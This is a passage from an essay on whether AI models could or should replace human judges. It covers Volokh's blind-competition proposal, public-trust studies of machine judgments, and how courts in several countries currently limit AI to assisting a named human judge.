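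Eric Alston and William Lehr focus on cases where existing law gives no answer. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they argue that computation can't replace judgment when the rules rest on values that people still dispute and renegotiate. They name three kinds of cases: new situations that the law didn't foresee, settled facts that could fall on either side of a legal line, and conflicts between goods that have no common measure. Hart's toy car could be either of the first two, and the conflict between the cashier's fright and the boy's need for his mother is the third.

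A model can still answer such a question, just as a judge can. If the law leaves both three years and four open, the model's "three" is no worse an answer than the judge's. But the model may lack the standing to settle a disputed question of value on behalf of everyone else. Paar's claim that the law entrusts discretion to the particular judge is much the same point. It describes what the law now requires of judges, which a legislature could change. These arguments need to establish whether a democracy may make that change.

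There is also a democratic argument for letting a model judge. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country founded in 2030 in which elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also tell people in advance whether something they plan to do is lawful. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute and keep their own views out of it, should welcome this if the model reads statutes better than judges do. The argument is democratic because voters have no say in the personal experiences that shape how a judge reads a law. This is a reasonable case for letting a model decide whether shouldering past a cashier is "force". It doesn't support letting a model choose between a three-year and a four-year sentence, because the legislature's words leave that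 choice open.

### Volokh's blind competition

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), the best-known case for machine judges, argues that it doesn't matter who decides. It proposes a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and a group of average judges, ten for example, each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts grades them without knowing which are the program's. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, Volokh thinks it is good enough to be a judge. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because most people don't get them.

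The panel grades the opinions by how persuasive they are. He reasons that if a program can write a persuasive brief for either side, it can also write the best opinion for each possible result and choose the result with the most persuasive opinion. A court would start by using the program to draft opinions. If judges kept adopting its drafts, the court would let it decide cases.

Volokh answers the objection about wisdom and compassion by arguing that we need wise and compassionate judgments, not judges who have those qualities. The panel can grade for compassion if it wants to. He treats sincerity the same way. Human judges often can't tell why they believed a witness either, so their explanations are also attempts to persuade. To check for prejudice, a court could give the program a case, make it forget that case, and then give it the same case with only the defendant's race changed, which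 nobody can do with a human judge.

When Volokh wrote this, no program could draft a usable opinion. Four years later Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had asked ChatGPT for a paragraph summarising an area of law and had put it in his judgment. Birss already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could check it.

But persuasiveness is a poor measure of discretion. In Carol's case, a good writer could defend either two and a half years or four, so a panel that finds one opinion persuasive hasn't shown that the other sentence is worse. Volokh's program would also favor whatever is easiest to defend on paper, so both the program and the panel would tend to miss a judge's good reason if it were hard to put into words. Volokh wants a different test for findings of fact, presumably because a persuasive story about who lied may be false.

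It is also hard to show that a program is more accurate than judges. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* argues that the comparison is very difficult to make in any area of law, including bail, where some commentators think machines are already more accurate.

But the deepest disagreement is over Volokh's claim, which no competition can test, that a judge's oath, integrity and sense of responsibility are all means to decisions that people find fair and sound. Medical diagnosis works like this, since patients want the right diagnosis and care little who makes it. Elections are different. Even if a pollster could predict every vote perfectly, most people would still want to hold the election, because the point is partly that the voters choose. Those who think Carol has a right to a human judge see her sentence as more like a vote than a diagnosis. It seems possible to hold each view about a different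 part of her case, and to want the best available forecast of whether she will come to court but a fellow citizen to decide how long she goes to prison.

### A judge with no body

The Inforrm essay is the opening speech from a debate at a barristers' conference, credited to Claude "as told to" the barrister Zoe McCallum. It argues for one side, with jokes, and is not necessarily sincere. Its main claim is that a judge without a body is fairer. Such a judge never gets hungry, has a bad morning or retires at 75. The speech lists four advantages of this judge, which are consistency, better assessment of credibility, reasons that others can inspect, and speed.

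These all concern performance, so evidence can settle them, and the evidence is mixed. The speech opens with the Israeli parole study, which is contested, as a footnote in the speech acknowledges. Watching witnesses' faces is a bad way to find liars, as the speech says, but it is wrong to expect much from machines that read faces, because facial signs of lying carry so little information. The speech expresses hope that curated training data will reduce bias, but Hu and colleagues still found plenty of bias in the models they tested. It describes research on inspecting a model's reasons as contested and still in progress.

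The strongest argument for AI judges is speed. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people were waiting three to five years for a trial. Anyone who argues that Carol deserves a human judge has to explain why she should wait four years for one. But contested Crown Court trials need jurors, barristers and courtrooms, so a faster judge probably wouldn't shorten the queue much. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, also doubts the savings and expects ministers to be "disappointed", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

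In his commentary *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) accepts most of the speech, including that people are more biased than current models, but asks why a machine judge still feels wrong. He answers that human beings, with 86 billion neurons, can sense countless variations between cases that they couldn't name, and that AIs are "toys" by comparison. Because this argument is about ability, Downes would have no objection left if a model proved able to respond to the same variations, and counting neurons doesn't show that it can't.

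### What people think of machine judges

Sumption gives two reasons why human beings should decide cases. The first is that judging needs empathy and an emotional and moral response, which bears on whether a machine would decide well. The second is that courts depend on people accepting decisions that go against them, and people will accept these less readily from a machine. The second reason would hold even if a model decided perfectly, but only while the public feels this way, which researchers can test.

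Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two vignette experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). People rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions this "human-AI fairness gap" in reporting a discussion among lawyers. In the experiments, the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. It seemed to come mainly from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness, and less from a feeling that it couldn't understand the litigant. If so, better models could answer much of the public's objection.

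Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported in 2022 that people saw algorithms as cheaper and faster but trusted human judges more, especially when a case was emotionally complicated. Carol's sentencing is emotionally complicated in a way that a disputed parking fine usually isn't.

Avery tested whether AI involvement changes how much moral authority people give a court ruling. All participants read the same ruling about permitted uses of a public park. Some were told that the judges had done all the work, others that AI had helped with the research, and others that AI had researched and drafted the opinion, which the court then approved. When told that AI had done both, people gave the ruling significantly less moral authority and thought it less able to change moral beliefs or signal what society accepts. The effect was smaller but still present when AI had only helped with the research. Avery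 found the same pattern with statutes.

Avery takes this as a sign that human authorship is part of what gives law its authority. But readers who learn that a machine did the research may suspect that the research is worse, even when the wording is identical. Telling participants that independent lawyers had checked the ruling and found no errors would help separate the two explanations. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few, use surveys and have modest samples.

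Other research suggests that people don't mind machine assistance in itself. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) asked people about government decisions on policing, school admissions and placing refugees. People thought the decisions were fairest when a human was heavily involved and used a machine's predictions, and least fair when the machine decided alone. These weren't court cases, which may explain why the results differ from Avery's.

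None of these participants had lost anything. Sumption's claim is about people who have, such as a man just sentenced to prison or a tenant who has lost her home. The best test would compare how often people who have actually lost their cases appeal, complain or disobey. Avery notes that courts using AI haven't seen a measurable fall in public trust, but also that much of this use is recent and hidden from the public.

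The machines may also change attitudes. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose paper The Living Library summarises, expect AI in courts to shift people's values from "equitable justice", or discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice", which suits efficiency and the appearance of impartiality. In thirty years people might accept a machine's refusal to make an exception for Carol because they had stopped expecting exceptions. The premise of Sumption's argument would then no longer be true, and people who value mercy would think things had got worse.

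### How courts now divide the work

Most official rules let a model read, search and summarise, but require a named judge to decide. Guidance for judges in England and Wales allows AI for summaries and administrative work, warns against relying on it for legal research and holds judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. China's highest court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide in their place. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble says that a human must make the final decision.

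India has perhaps the strongest motive to delegate more to AI. It had over 56 million pending cases in June 2026, according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, yet its proposed court rules would keep AI from judging them. The High Court of Kerala had already told the state's lower courts in 2025 not to use AI to reach findings or write judgments.

German courts delegate a good deal of work in bulk litigation to software. OLGA sorts similar appeals, and Frauke extracts facts and helps assemble draft judgments from standard passages, for example when airline passengers claim compensation for delays. Such cases leave judges little discretion. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was building a robot judge for small claims, despite frequent reports that the country has one, which Avery repeats with an "allegedly".

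Todd Smith, John Howard, who is an appeal judge in Washington, and Ralph Edezhath want courts to work out more exactly where a model may be used. Their abstract, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), proposes a way to identify which steps in deciding a case can use a strong model without violating due process. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton 2026) describes a panel on which judges also preferred practical limits within their own chambers to outright bans, while insisting that human judgment and final accountability stay with the judge.

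Reserving the final decision for a human satisfies Brennan-Marquez and Henderson on paper but may do less in practice. Avery cites a 2025 experiment by Adriana Salatino and colleagues in which people tended to defer to AI in moral decisions and felt less responsible for them. If Carol's judge reads a fluent draft recommending three years and signs it, a person who could be tried has technically sentenced her but left the weighing of her case to the model. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the judge to write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before reading the draft.

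Machines are most likely to go further in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Volokh suggested it as a testing ground. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides have to choose it, and a human arbitrator reviews the award. Consent weakens the objections about a machine's right to decide, because the parties chose to have it judge them.

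It is less clear that consent would work for Carol. If she were in jail awaiting trial and could have a human judge in two years or a machine tomorrow, she would very likely choose the machine. She would be choosing it to escape the wait, and that wouldn't show she had given up her claim to a human judge.
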